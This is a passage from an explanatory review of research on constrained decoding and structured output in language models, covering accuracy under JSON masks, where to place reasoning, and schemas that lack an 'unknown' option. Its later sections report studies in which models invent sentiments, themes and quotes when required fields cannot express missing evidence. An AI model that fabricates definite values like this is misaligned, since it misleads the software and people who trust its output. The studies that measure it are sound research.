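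They also separated three kinds of rule that a mask can enforce. A format-only rule requires a JSON object with certain fields but lets the answer be any string. A validity rule adds what the caller knows about the answer, such as that it has four letters. A reasoning rule constrains the model's written reasoning, in this case by making it start with "Let's think step by step".

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the four-name puzzles for six of the models. In the first three columns of scores, the model reasons in a JSON field. In the last three, it reasons in free text and then writes a JSON object that contains only the answer.

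| Model | JSON reasoning: no mask | Format-only | With validity rule | Free reasoning: no mask | Format-only | With validity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 35.8 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
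| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.4 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

With greedy decoding and strict scoring, neither of these rules could lower a score, so the informative result is how much the scores rose.

The format-only rule helped most when a model usually broke the format. Gemma's score on GSM8K rose from 0 to 86.7% with format and validity rules, because only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs matched the required JSON. Common failures included writing an explanation before the object and putting the object inside a Markdown code block. Nguyen and colleagues counted both as wrong because the prompt had asked for neither. Many programs remove the code-block markers automatically, so they would gain less. The strict scoring probably accounts for most of the disagreement with Lee and colleagues, who gave credit for such answers and found that masking lowered scores by 1.6 points.

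The validity rule raised scores by up to 17.4 points even when the format was already correct. In one puzzle, the model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". The rule required four letters, so the decoder produced "oyaa". The mask had supplied the answer's length, which the model had failed to use. On GSM8K, the gains came mainly from how numbers were written, such as 28 instead of 28.00.

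The reasoning rule had little consistent effect. It raised two small Qwen models' GSM8K scores by about two points and changed the other models' scores by less than one. On the competition problems, three models improved by 1 to 2.5 points and Qwen3.5 4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. Scores varied by 2 to 6 points between runs, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

In a smaller experiment, Nguyen and colleagues made the mask contradict the prompt. They asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". The models could still express either verdict, yet their accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. A mask that allowed only the two requested labels changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. A constraint that changes only surface form can therefore lower accuracy if it forbids the words the model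 would otherwise use.

The table also shows that, with the validity rule on, Llama solved 2.0% of the puzzles when it reasoned in a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned in free text. Some models probably did worse with JSON because they had less room to reason. Qwen3 1.7B, for example, wrote an average of 73 tokens in JSON and 157 with free reasoning. But the prompts also asked for different formats, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the requested format from the effect of the amount of reasoning.

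### Valid objects with wrong values

Companies often use structured output to copy facts out of documents, which takes less reasoning than a maths problem. *The Structured Output Benchmark* tested 21 models on this kind of copying. Each model received a passage, a question and a schema. The passages came from Wikipedia, scanned documents and meeting recordings, all supplied as text.

The models usually followed the schema but often filled it with wrong values. The best model for each type of passage got 83.0% of the values right on Wikipedia, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meetings. GPT-5.4's output for the Wikipedia passages matched the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its objects were completely correct. In one meeting, the participants gave a product's target age as 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35".

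Some of the errors come from strict scoring, which counts "USA" as wrong if the answer key has "United States" and penalises correct items listed in a different order. The benchmark's publisher, JigsawStack, has a commercial interest in the results because one of the 21 models is its own.

The errors don't show that format constraints reduce accuracy. The main test put the schema in the prompt and used no mask, so masking didn't cause the errors. The test also had no plain-text version for comparison, so it can't measure the effect of asking for structured output. A smaller test on 115 meeting transcripts isolated the effect of enforcing the schema. The last two columns of the table estimate accuracy among valid outputs by dividing the share of correct values by the share of valid outputs.

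| Model | Valid outputs: prompt only | Valid outputs: enforced | Correct values: prompt only | Correct values: enforced | Accuracy if valid: prompt only | Accuracy if valid: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 95.6 | 23.7 | 27.0 | 27.6 | 28.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3 | 86.9 | 19.0 | 21.2 | 24.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9 | 80.8 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 21.4 |

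The benchmark scores every value in an invalid output as zero, so making more outputs valid raises the score even if the model reads the transcript no better. Among valid outputs, enforcement changed accuracy by less than one point. GPT-5.4 produced fewer valid outputs with enforcement. The reason is unclear, but the limit of 2,048 output tokens may have cut some objects off before they were complete.

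Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, without a mask and with masks from Outlines and XGrammar. Without a mask, the models' outputs matched the schema on 11 to 14 of the tasks. With either engine, they matched on all 14. Content scores rose too. Llama 3.2 1B went from 77.1% to 98.6% with XGrammar, higher than the 3B version's 77.7% without a mask. With a mask, the 3B version reached 99.1%.

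Some of the largest gains came from correcting small type errors. Two models had copied the prices on a receipt as text ("4.98" in quotation marks) where the schema required numbers. The mask forced them to write numbers, and their scores on the task rose from zero to 100%. But when a task required one function call to search the web and another to send an email, Qwen3 0.6B made only the search. The schema required at least one call, so the mask allowed the incomplete answer. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls and got full marks, although its email contained only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." in the body.

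The number of failures also depended on scoring. Chavan found that 10 of 23 apparent content errors were differences in punctuation or spacing, such as "Inc." for "Inc". The two engines also gave different scores. Llama 3.2 1B got 92.9% with Outlines and 98.6% with XGrammar. The engines probably translated the schemas into slightly different grammars, for example in the spaces they permitted, because with greedy decoding they would have produced identical outputs if they had allowed exactly the same strings. With only 14 tasks and one run of each, the study is better evidence about the types of error than about their frequency.

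### Larger and newer models

Lee and colleagues tested four commercial models, and the results suggest that the loss isn't inevitable. GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points on the reasoning tasks with a format request in the prompt and 8.0 when a mask also enforced the format. Three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, gained 1.2 to 2.5 points on average from the request alone. Enforcing a JSON schema didn't lower average accuracy for any of the three.

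Some of the newer models' gains were large. GPT-5.4 nano scored 13.5 points higher on logic puzzles when the prompt asked for JSON. For both GPT-5.4 nano and Grok, Lee and colleagues examined 100 puzzles that the model had solved only in a structured format. Most of the plain-text failures were real reasoning errors, so scoring problems don't explain most of the gains. Having to fill in a reasoning field may have led the models to work through the clues more carefully.

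GPT-5.4 nano, however, did much worse when a mask enforced formats other than JSON. Its maths score fell by 59.4 points with XML and 28.7 with LaTeX, although asking for these formats without a mask lowered it by less than 3 points. Its answers became much shorter, and some contained a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a solution. With the same XML prompt and mask, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4 nano. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the newer model on enforced JSON and that the training didn't carry over to other grammars. The mask clearly caused this loss, so the small average loss from masking in open models doesn't guarantee that every combination of model and grammar will lose so little.

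Larger models may lose less accuracy, but size can't be the only factor. When Nguyen and colleagues enforced both the format and validity rules, reasoning in JSON lowered the smallest Qwen model's accuracy on the four-name puzzles by 55 points and the 27-billion-parameter model's by 2.4. But Lee and colleagues found nearly equal losses for Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. Training on structured output could explain why some newer models avoid the loss, but commercial developers haven't published enough about their training to confirm it.

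None of these studies tested the largest current commercial models. The four commercial models in *The Format Tax* are small, inexpensive versions, and the only test that enforced a schema on GPT-5.4 used 115 transcripts with hidden reasoning turned off. The reasoning experiments also used very simple schemas, usually with one field for the working and one for the answer. ExtractBench used larger models and schemas, but it mainly showed which schemas the interfaces accept. It is therefore unknown whether a leading model with hidden reasoning loses accuracy when it must solve a hard problem and fill in a large schema.

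## How can a model reason if its answer must fit a grammar?

If a grammar allows only `true` or `false`, a model has to answer in its first token and can't write out any reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues prove in *CRANE* that this limits which problems a model can solve, however well it's trained. They also prove that a grammar with room for reasoning before the answer removes the limit.

Their example is reachability, the problem of deciding whether a driver can get from one town to another on a map of one-way roads. Suppose the roads run from A to C, B to F, C to D, D to B and E to F. A driver can get from A to F, but only through C, D and B. The natural way to find this route is to follow the roads one at a time, since we can't tell that D matters until we reach C.

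### What a model can work out in one step

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers and pass the text through each layer once to produce a token. A bigger map gives every layer more to process but doesn't add layers, so the network still has the same limit on how many steps it can do in which each depends on the one before.

Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits. A circuit is a set of simple gates connected without loops, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input is. The number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in the input's length. Each input length has its own circuit, but one simple program must be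 able to generate them all, so nobody can build uncomputable answers into the circuits. Circuits within these limits can still multiply numbers and sort lists.

The proof builds on a 2023 result by Merrill and Sabharwal. They showed that a threshold circuit of some fixed depth C can do everything a transformer does to produce one token, if the precision of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If a grammar allows finitely many answers, the longest has a fixed number of tokens, N. The mask adds only a fixed list of allowed tokens at each step. N copies of the circuit in a row have depth N × C, and neither number depends on the length of the question. A model under such a grammar can therefore solve only problems in TC0.

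Reachability is probably not in TC0. It belongs to NL, the class of problems that a computer can solve by making lucky guesses with very little memory. For the road map, the computer only has to remember the current town and the number of roads taken, and then guess the next road. If reachability were in TC0, every other problem in NL would be too, but most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ. If they do, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the right `true|false` answer for maps of every size.

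### Adding reasoning to the grammar

Banerjee and colleagues then extend the grammar with a new top rule:

output → reasoning answer

The answer still has to follow the original grammar, but the reasoning can be as long as the model needs. This is provably enough to simulate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes and can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. For every Turing machine, there is a transformer that writes one token for each step the machine takes and then writes the machine's answer. Each token records the machine's state, the symbols at its current position on the tapes and the direction it moves. There are finitely many combinations of these, so the vocabulary is finite.

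The number of steps can be any polynomial in the length of the input. For the road map, the machine could mark town A, then mark every town it can reach by one road from a marked town, and repeat until nothing changes. With n towns, this takes at most n rounds. The number of layers in the network stays the same, but the network reads its earlier tokens at every step, so the chain of dependent operations grows with the length of the reasoning.

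### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it doesn't show that any particular map is too big. A circuit can find long routes by doubling. Given all pairs of towns with a route of up to k roads, one more stage of fixed depth finds all pairs with a route of up to 2k, so ten stages are enough for 1,024 roads. A transformer with a few dozen layers might therefore handle long routes in one step, though training may not produce a network that does this.

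A fixed limit on output length has the same effect as a finite grammar. If a service never generates more than 100,000 tokens per request, including hidden reasoning, then N is at most 100,000 and the model is confined to TC0 by the same proof, with or without a schema. The theorem's contrast holds only if the reasoning can keep growing with the input. For real systems, the result is better read as explaining why a model can do more with thousands of steps than with one.

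The limit also depends on TC0 and NL being different, which nobody has proved. While the limit applies to every transformer with a fixed number of layers, the result about reasoning only shows that a suitable transformer exists for each Turing machine, not that a commercial model would make good use of extra room to reason.

Banerjee and colleagues prove the limit only for grammars that allow finitely many answers. It doesn't cover schemas with a string field of unlimited length, so it can't explain most of the accuracy losses in the previous section, which occurred with schemas that had such a field for reasoning. The limit may not apply even to `{"reachable": true}` if the JSON grammar allows unlimited whitespace, because a specially built network could record its intermediate steps in spaces and tabs. It also doesn't apply where the mask isn't applied to hidden reasoning, as in some commercial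 products, because the model can take many steps before the grammar takes effect.

### Four places for the reasoning

A developer can choose where to put the reasoning, as long as it comes before the answer. The table shows what a model might write about the road map if the calling program needs a true/false value.

| Where the model reasons | Calls | Text outside the mask | Text under the mask |
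|---|---|---|---|
| A field before the answer | 1 | None | `{"reasoning": "A leads to C, C to D, D to B and B to F.", "reachable": true}` |
| Free text before a trigger | 1 | A leads to C, C to D, D to B and B to F. | `{"reachable": true}` |
| A separate first call | 2 | The same sentence, as the whole first response | `{"reachable": true}` |
| Hidden reasoning | 1 | The same sentence, in thinking tokens | `{"reachable": true}` |

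### A reasoning field, and why it has to come first

A reasoning field is the easiest option because it needs only a small change to the schema. If the developer puts the fields in the wrong order, however, the model might write:

`{"reachable": false, "reasoning": "A leads only to C, and the only roads to F are from B and E."}`

Both statements in the explanation are true, but they don't show that F is out of reach. The model had to choose between `true` and `false` before writing any working, and it couldn't change the value afterwards. This object looks as well reasoned to the calling program as a correct one. Anthropic's interface reorders optional fields, which making both fields required avoids.

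*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that a prompt designed to improve a model's reasoning stopped working when the output had to start with the conclusion. It cites Turpin and colleagues, who found that models nudged towards a wrong answer wrote plausible justifications for it, and accuracy fell by up to 36%. It also cites Lanham and colleagues, who found that on questions that mainly test knowledge, a model often had its answer before it wrote any reasoning, so field order probably matters less for such questions.

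*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) measured how much a reasoning field helps. The models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four types, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. The labels were invented words such as "tomil", so a model had to use the definitions in the schema. The table gives the percentage of correct labels without hidden reasoning, averaged over five runs.

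| Model | Label only | Reasoning field, then label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.8 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got every label right without the reasoning field, so this task couldn't show whether the field helps them. The test had only 48 messages, so each one changes a score by about two percentage points. Lin didn't test the reverse order, so the gains show that having a reasoning field helps, but not that putting it first does.

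Reasoning first can make an answer harder to extract from ordinary text. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found noisier output when the explanation came before the answer. Fine-tuning largely removed this problem, and a mask should too, because the answer then has its own field. Field order may also matter less for diffusion language models, the subject of *Thinking Out of Order* (2026). These models don't have to write from left to right, so they can fill in a later field before an earlier one.

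### Switching to the grammar at a trigger

A reasoning field still makes the model write its working as a JSON string. A trigger, like the tool-call tags described earlier, lets the model write ordinary text until the grammar starts. CRANE, a method from Banerjee and colleagues, uses double angle brackets for this. A model might write that c cars are in a car park and nc more arrive, "so the total becomes `<<c + nc>>`". The engine applies the grammar only between the brackets, and the model can write any number of bracketed formulas. Examples in the prompt show the model how to use the brackets.

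They tested nine open models on GSM-Symbolic, the maths problems with variables in place of numbers. Their results allow a comparison of reasoning and masking, with these average scores:

| | No mask | Mask on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Formula only | 27.0 | 28.3 |
| Reasoning, then formula | 31.6 | 36.7 |

When models gave only a formula, adding the mask never lowered a model's score by more than one point, so their low scores came from the lack of reasoning, not from masking. With reasoning, the mask helped by preventing syntax errors, which affected about one in nine of the unmasked formulas. CRANE beat the best of the other methods by 2 to 10 points, depending on the model. The scores are whole numbers, so the test probably had 100 problems, and some of these gains would be only two or three problems. CRANE wrote an average of 196 tokens per problem, compared with 26 for a masked formula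 alone and 185 for reasoning without a mask.

The other test was FOLIO, a set of 203 English arguments that a model has to translate into logical formulas. The grammar already let the model reason in comments, but CRANE still scored 3 to 7 points higher than masking the whole output on the three models tested, and it used a similar number of tokens or fewer. This suggests that the models reasoned better in free text than in comments inside the formulas. Masking the whole output did better than free reasoning without a mask, because 29% to 46% of the unmasked translations didn't compile.

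A trigger can start the grammar before the model has finished reasoning. *Thinking Before Constraining*, by Nguyen and colleagues, tests In-Writing, a method in which the model reasons in free text and ends with one JSON object. Qwen3.5 9B solved 61.9% of GSM8K problems when either an opening brace or the stop token started the grammar, compared with 93.4% when only the stop token did. Braces are common in mathematical notation, such as `\frac{1}{2}`, so the engine probably interrupted the model's working. When the stop token is the only trigger, the model finishes its response, then the engine discards the stop token and makes the model add the JSON object.

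The next table compares this version of In-Writing with a JSON reasoning field and with a second call in which a larger model, Qwen3 32B, extracts the answer without a mask. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over nine prompt wordings.

| Task | Model | JSON reasoning field | Second call | In-Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Qwen3 1.7B | 66.9 | 73.7 | 76.2 |
| | SmolLM3 3B | 46.7 | 81.8 | 83.0 |
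| | Qwen3 8B | 89.2 | 89.8 | 91.8 |
| | Qwen3.5 9B | 85.7 | 92.1 | 93.4 |
| Last letters | Qwen3 1.7B | 45.4 | 60.7 | 69.7 |
| | SmolLM3 3B | 13.9 | 54.2 | 65.3 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| | Qwen3.5 9B | 77.0 | 86.8 | 91.7 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3 1.7B | 27.7 | 44.4 | 44.7 |
| | SmolLM3 3B | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.3 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 84.6 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| | Qwen3.5 9B | 92.7 | 94.9 | 95.1 |

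The JSON field did worst in all but one of these cases. But the test probably exaggerates its disadvantage, because the prompts specified a plain-text answer while the mask allowed only JSON from the first token.

The second call and In-Writing started from identical reasoning, so their scores differ only because of how each extracted the answer. In-Writing's biggest advantage over the second call was 27 points, when Gemma 2 9B had to choose a diagnosis. Nguyen and colleagues found that on this task the model in the second call sometimes put a conversational phrase before the correct diagnosis, so the answer failed an exact match. A mask on the second call would have prevented that. On GSM-Symbolic, In-Writing beat CRANE for seven of eight models, though the two studies graded answers differently.

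In-Writing can also copy its own answer wrongly. In one maths problem, the reasoning ended with "$52,500" but the JSON object contained "52". The mask may have blocked the comma, leaving the model no way to continue except to close the field. (Neither number was correct.)

Adding the object takes 5 to 20 tokens and no extra call, but the developer needs control over the decoder. In a commercial interface, a developer can get a similar result by having the model reason in ordinary text before it calls a strict tool, because the mask covers only the tool's arguments.

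### Formatting the answer in a second call

Letting the model reason in one call and give its constrained answer in a second works with any interface. Reddy and colleagues developed a version called draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes a draft without constraints. The second call includes this draft in the prompt and applies the mask starting with the first output token. They argue that the draft raises the feasible mass, the probability the model gives to allowed tokens, so the mask changes the model's probabilities less.

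With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the share of GSM8K problems with a correct and valid answer rose from 15.2% under an ordinary mask to 39.0% with a draft. Across six models and four problem sets, Reddy and colleagues report a rise from 32.9% to 43.5%, although their detailed results average 44.0%. The ordinary GSM8K schema already included a list of reasoning steps before the answer, so the gain on that test didn't come from giving the model a place to reason where it had none.

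Their results on 500 competition maths problems help show where the ordinary mask loses accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the columns headed "valid only", a correct answer in a malformed object counts as wrong.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON requested, valid only | Mask, valid only | Draft, then mask, valid only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
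| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that masking causes most of the loss, because asking for JSON lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, while adding the mask lowered them by roughly another 10 to 30. But if malformed objects count as wrong, the mask did about as well as the request alone. The mask didn't turn malformed objects with correct answers into valid objects with correct answers. LaTeX's backslashes may again be the reason, since a model that fails to double one can produce a malformed object, and a mask that blocks this can push the model towards a different answer.

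The draft only partly solved the problem. In the four models that Reddy and colleagues examined, the formatting call lost between 16% and 27% of the answers that the draft had got right. It corrected at most 3.3% of the wrong ones, so the quality of the draft limited the final score.

Part of the draft's benefit comes from generating more tokens. When both methods had the same total number of tokens, the draft's advantage on these problems was 9.4 points for the 1B model, but 3.4 for the 1.5B model and 3.6 for the 8B model. With a draft of only 256 tokens, the 8B model scored 0.6 points above the ordinary mask.

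The formatting model can be smaller than the one that writes the draft. On GSM8K, a 7B model with a 1.5B formatter scored about 91%, compared with 86% for a 14B model under an ordinary mask.

Making two calls can take less than twice as long as making one. On the competition problems, Qwen2.5 7B took 1.57 minutes with the ordinary mask and 1.78 minutes with a draft, 13% more. For the 1.5B model, the increase was 46%. The draft added little time on the 7B model because this setup generated free text very quickly, in 0.15 minutes for all 500 problems. Masked generation took nearly all the time, so with a faster grammar engine the draft would account for a larger share. A developer who uses a commercial interface also pays for the question and the draft as input to the second call.

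### Leaving the reasoning hidden

Hidden reasoning needs no extra field, trigger or call. Providers generally charge for the thinking tokens, which can greatly outnumber the tokens in a short JSON answer. *The Format Tax* found that hidden reasoning removed most of the gap between structured and plain-text answers.

Reddy and colleagues found a case where reasoning freely before a constrained answer wasn't enough to preserve accuracy. A 1.5B DeepSeek model trained to reason before answering solved 63.2% of the competition problems when it could answer in plain text, but 51.2% when a mask constrained its final answer. When Qwen2.5 1.5B formatted the answer from the DeepSeek model's reasoning instead, the score rose to 62.6%. The researchers take this as evidence that a mask on the answer alone can do substantial harm. But the recovery may only show that Qwen is better than the DeepSeek model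 at writing JSON.

Hidden reasoning also had uneven effects in Lin's labelling test. When the schema had no reasoning field, hidden reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 80% to 100%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81.7% with it and 82.9% without. Adding the field while hidden reasoning was on raised Sonnet's score to 99.2%. Lin attributes this gain to the field making the model work with the definitions in the schema. Alternatively, Sonnet may have done little hidden reasoning on such short messages, and the required field may have made it do work it would otherwise have skipped.

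## What happens when the true answer does not fit the schema?

A model can reason well and still be unable to give the answer it reaches. Suppose a company uses a model to read support tickets, and its schema has a required `sentiment` field with two values, "positive" and "negative". One ticket records only that a customer rang and that nobody transcribed the call. The right answer is that the customer's mood is unknown, but the schema only lets the model choose "positive" or "negative".

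A closed, required field like this prevents the model from answering "I don't know". The model also can't say that the question doesn't apply, for example because the ticket is a test message with no customer behind it. It can't add a qualification, such as that the customer likes the product but is angry about the delivery, and it can't decline to judge. A constraint can also block a safety refusal that the model was trained to give.

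The theorem that masking can't lower accuracy doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the constraint allows the correct answer. Rescaling also hides how badly the permitted values fit. If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.1%, "positive" 0.01%, and the rest to words such as "unknown", rescaling raises "negative" to 91%. The company's software then receives the same object as it would for a clearly angry customer.

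### One question in three formats

*PhantomFill*, a preprint by an independent researcher (Usman, 2026), measured how often models invent an answer when the true one does not fit the schema. The main test used 40 synthetic social media posts. Each showed how many likes and replies it had received, but not the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people had reacted. Any definite answer was invented, so a short program could score the JSON outputs. A language model judged the prose outputs.

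Thirteen models each answered in a few sentences of prose, in a JSON schema with escape values, and in a JSON schema without them. The escape values were `insufficient_evidence` for closed fields and null for strings and lists. The schema without escape values required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction. In this part of the study, the schemas were only in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of outputs with invented content, starting with the models that invented least in prose.

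| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
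| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, but in all 40 answers when the schema had no escape values. It reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. Ten of the thirteen models invented a reaction in every answer under that schema.

Usman concludes that the schema itself causes models to invent a reaction. That is convincing for GPT-5.5, where the increase is far too large to be chance. The next largest increase was Gemma 4 E4B's, from 65% to 100%. But on average the nine open models already invented a reaction in 91% of their prose answers, so the required fields could raise that average by at most nine points. Sonnet did slightly better with a schema than without one.

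Haiku invented nothing when the schema lacked escape values, because in all 40 trials it broke the format and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. When the schema offered escape values, it usually filled in the form, and 58% of its outputs contained inventions. Opus broke the format in 39 of 53 trials.

A program that expects JSON would treat these refusals as errors, and a mask would have blocked them. Haiku's zero is therefore weak evidence of what it would do under enforcement. The refusal signals in commercial interfaces are designed for safety refusals, and Usman didn't test whether models also use them when evidence is missing.

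The commercial models ran inside their makers' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that such instructions would make the measured effect smaller. They could also make it larger, since a coding tool's instructions may encourage output that a program can parse.

### Enumerations, strings and refusals

A second test used 20 support tickets. Each gave details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, with a note that nobody had transcribed the call. Without escape values, GPT-5.5 chose a definite sentiment for all 20. It described one customer, who had a high-priority ticket and three earlier contacts, as "frustrated". But it invented complaints in only three outputs and never invented a quote, instead filling the quote field with a disclaimer such as "no quote available".

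Usman concludes that models invent most in fields that cannot hold a disclaimer, and counts lists with a minimum length among them. The results support this for enumerations but not for lists, because 17 of the 20 complaint lists contained no invention. A list of strings can hold a disclaimer, as a single string can.

"Frustrated" may be a sensible guess, but the field can't mark it as a guess. Software that counts frustrated customers will count this case together with those where the model had read a transcript. The disclaimer in the quote field won't prevent this unless the software also reads that field.

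The Claude models invented nothing about the tickets. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time, while Opus returned JSON in its own schema, with the status `insufficient_data` and a reason. When the tickets included transcripts, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the Claude models weren't refusing indiscriminately.

Sonnet had invented reactions to 90% of the posts, so its behaviour on one type of document did not reliably predict its behaviour on another. Usman suggests that Sonnet may have learned in training that attributing invented statements to one person is worse than describing a crowd. The ticket schema also had a field for a verbatim quote, which made the missing evidence more obvious.

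An instruction in the prompt didn't reliably solve the problem. In an earlier version of the task, telling models not to infer sentiment cut the rate of invented answers in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the same instruction made no difference to four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4's rate fell from 100% to zero, but only because it returned null in every field. The schema didn't allow null, so a mask would have blocked that response. Each model had only ten trials in this test.

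### Why an escape value may go unused

Usman also ran five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, under a mask. Without escape values, the models invented content in 98% to 100% of trials. This was almost certain to happen because the mask required a definite sentiment. When the mask allowed escape values, the models never used one for the sentiment, themes or representative reaction in 200 trials. They used one 12 times for the level of controversy, in objects that already contained invented answers in the other fields.

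Usman takes this selective use as evidence that the models detect the option but avoid it when using it would mean giving no answer. A simpler explanation is that these models rarely detected that the evidence was missing. They had invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their prose answers. If they had invented reactions at the same rate under the mask, they would have used the escape value in about 12 of the 200 trials instead of none, so the mask can explain only a small part of the failure. GPT-5.5 and Opus, which usually did use the escape values when prompted, weren't in this test.

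Language models have difficulty recognising when a question has no answer, even when they can reply in prose. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested this on a wide range of unanswerable questions and found that performance ranged from near perfect on one dataset to almost no correct abstentions on another. Larger models weren't consistently better.

The wording of the escape value may matter too. If a model would write "unknown" but the only escape value the mask allows is `insufficient_evidence`, rescaling may give most of the probability of "unknown" to a definite answer. In the film-review experiment described earlier, models became less accurate when the mask allowed only substitutes for the requested labels. Usman didn't try different names for the escape value.

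A model may also need an explicit invitation to give no answer. Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025), in *Depth and Autonomy*, asked GPT-5 for evidence that a seventh-century letter on government advocates a two-chamber legislature. The letter contains no such evidence. GPT-5 supplied an average of 5.3 pieces of evidence when the prompt asked for 0 to 10, and 7.4 when it asked for 1 to 10.

They then added a sentence allowing the model to answer that there was no evidence. GPT-5 gave that answer in all 50 runs with the 0-to-10 range and in 49 of 50 with the 1-to-10 range. This test used prompts without a mask, and the added sentence may have hinted at the right answer. The letter didn't contain evidence in any version, so the test can't show whether the sentence would make the model overlook real evidence.

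The nearest independent test of enforcement is *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), which examines whether models correctly decide not to call a tool. It found that constrained decoding made these decisions less accurate and made models more likely to call a tool. A grammar changes both which tokens a model may write and where its output ends. When the model should not call a tool, these two changes had opposite effects that could almost cancel out, so a simple comparison with and without the grammar could miss both. Almost all the abstentions that the grammar corrected had been unreadable outputs, so the grammar was fixing their format rather than the model's decision.

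### Escape values that models use too often

Adding an escape value can also make a model abstain from questions it could have answered. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models logic problems whose answers were all true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions with four answers, the extra option had little effect.

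Models chose the extra option almost as often when it was labelled "Cerulean" as when it was labelled "Unknown", and one wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers abstention even when models can answer correctly. When they removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models answered about 66% correctly.

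However, guessing would give 50%. If the models either knew an answer or guessed, 66% means that they knew only about a third of the answers. For the rest, "Unknown" was a fair description of what they could work out. The extra option is therefore harmful only if the caller prefers a guess to no answer. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often when it was correct, so they weren't choosing it at random.

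A schema may also leave no room for a qualified answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they ranked higher. When "Equal Preference" and "Depends" were also allowed, models gave one of those answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. If the models had been forced to choose one of the two values, those answers would have been recorded as preferences.

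The models may have given some of these neutral answers only because the option was there, as with "Unknown". But leaving out the neutral answers made the remaining preferences better predictors of what the models chose in specific dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. This suggests that many of the forced choices had been weak or arbitrary.

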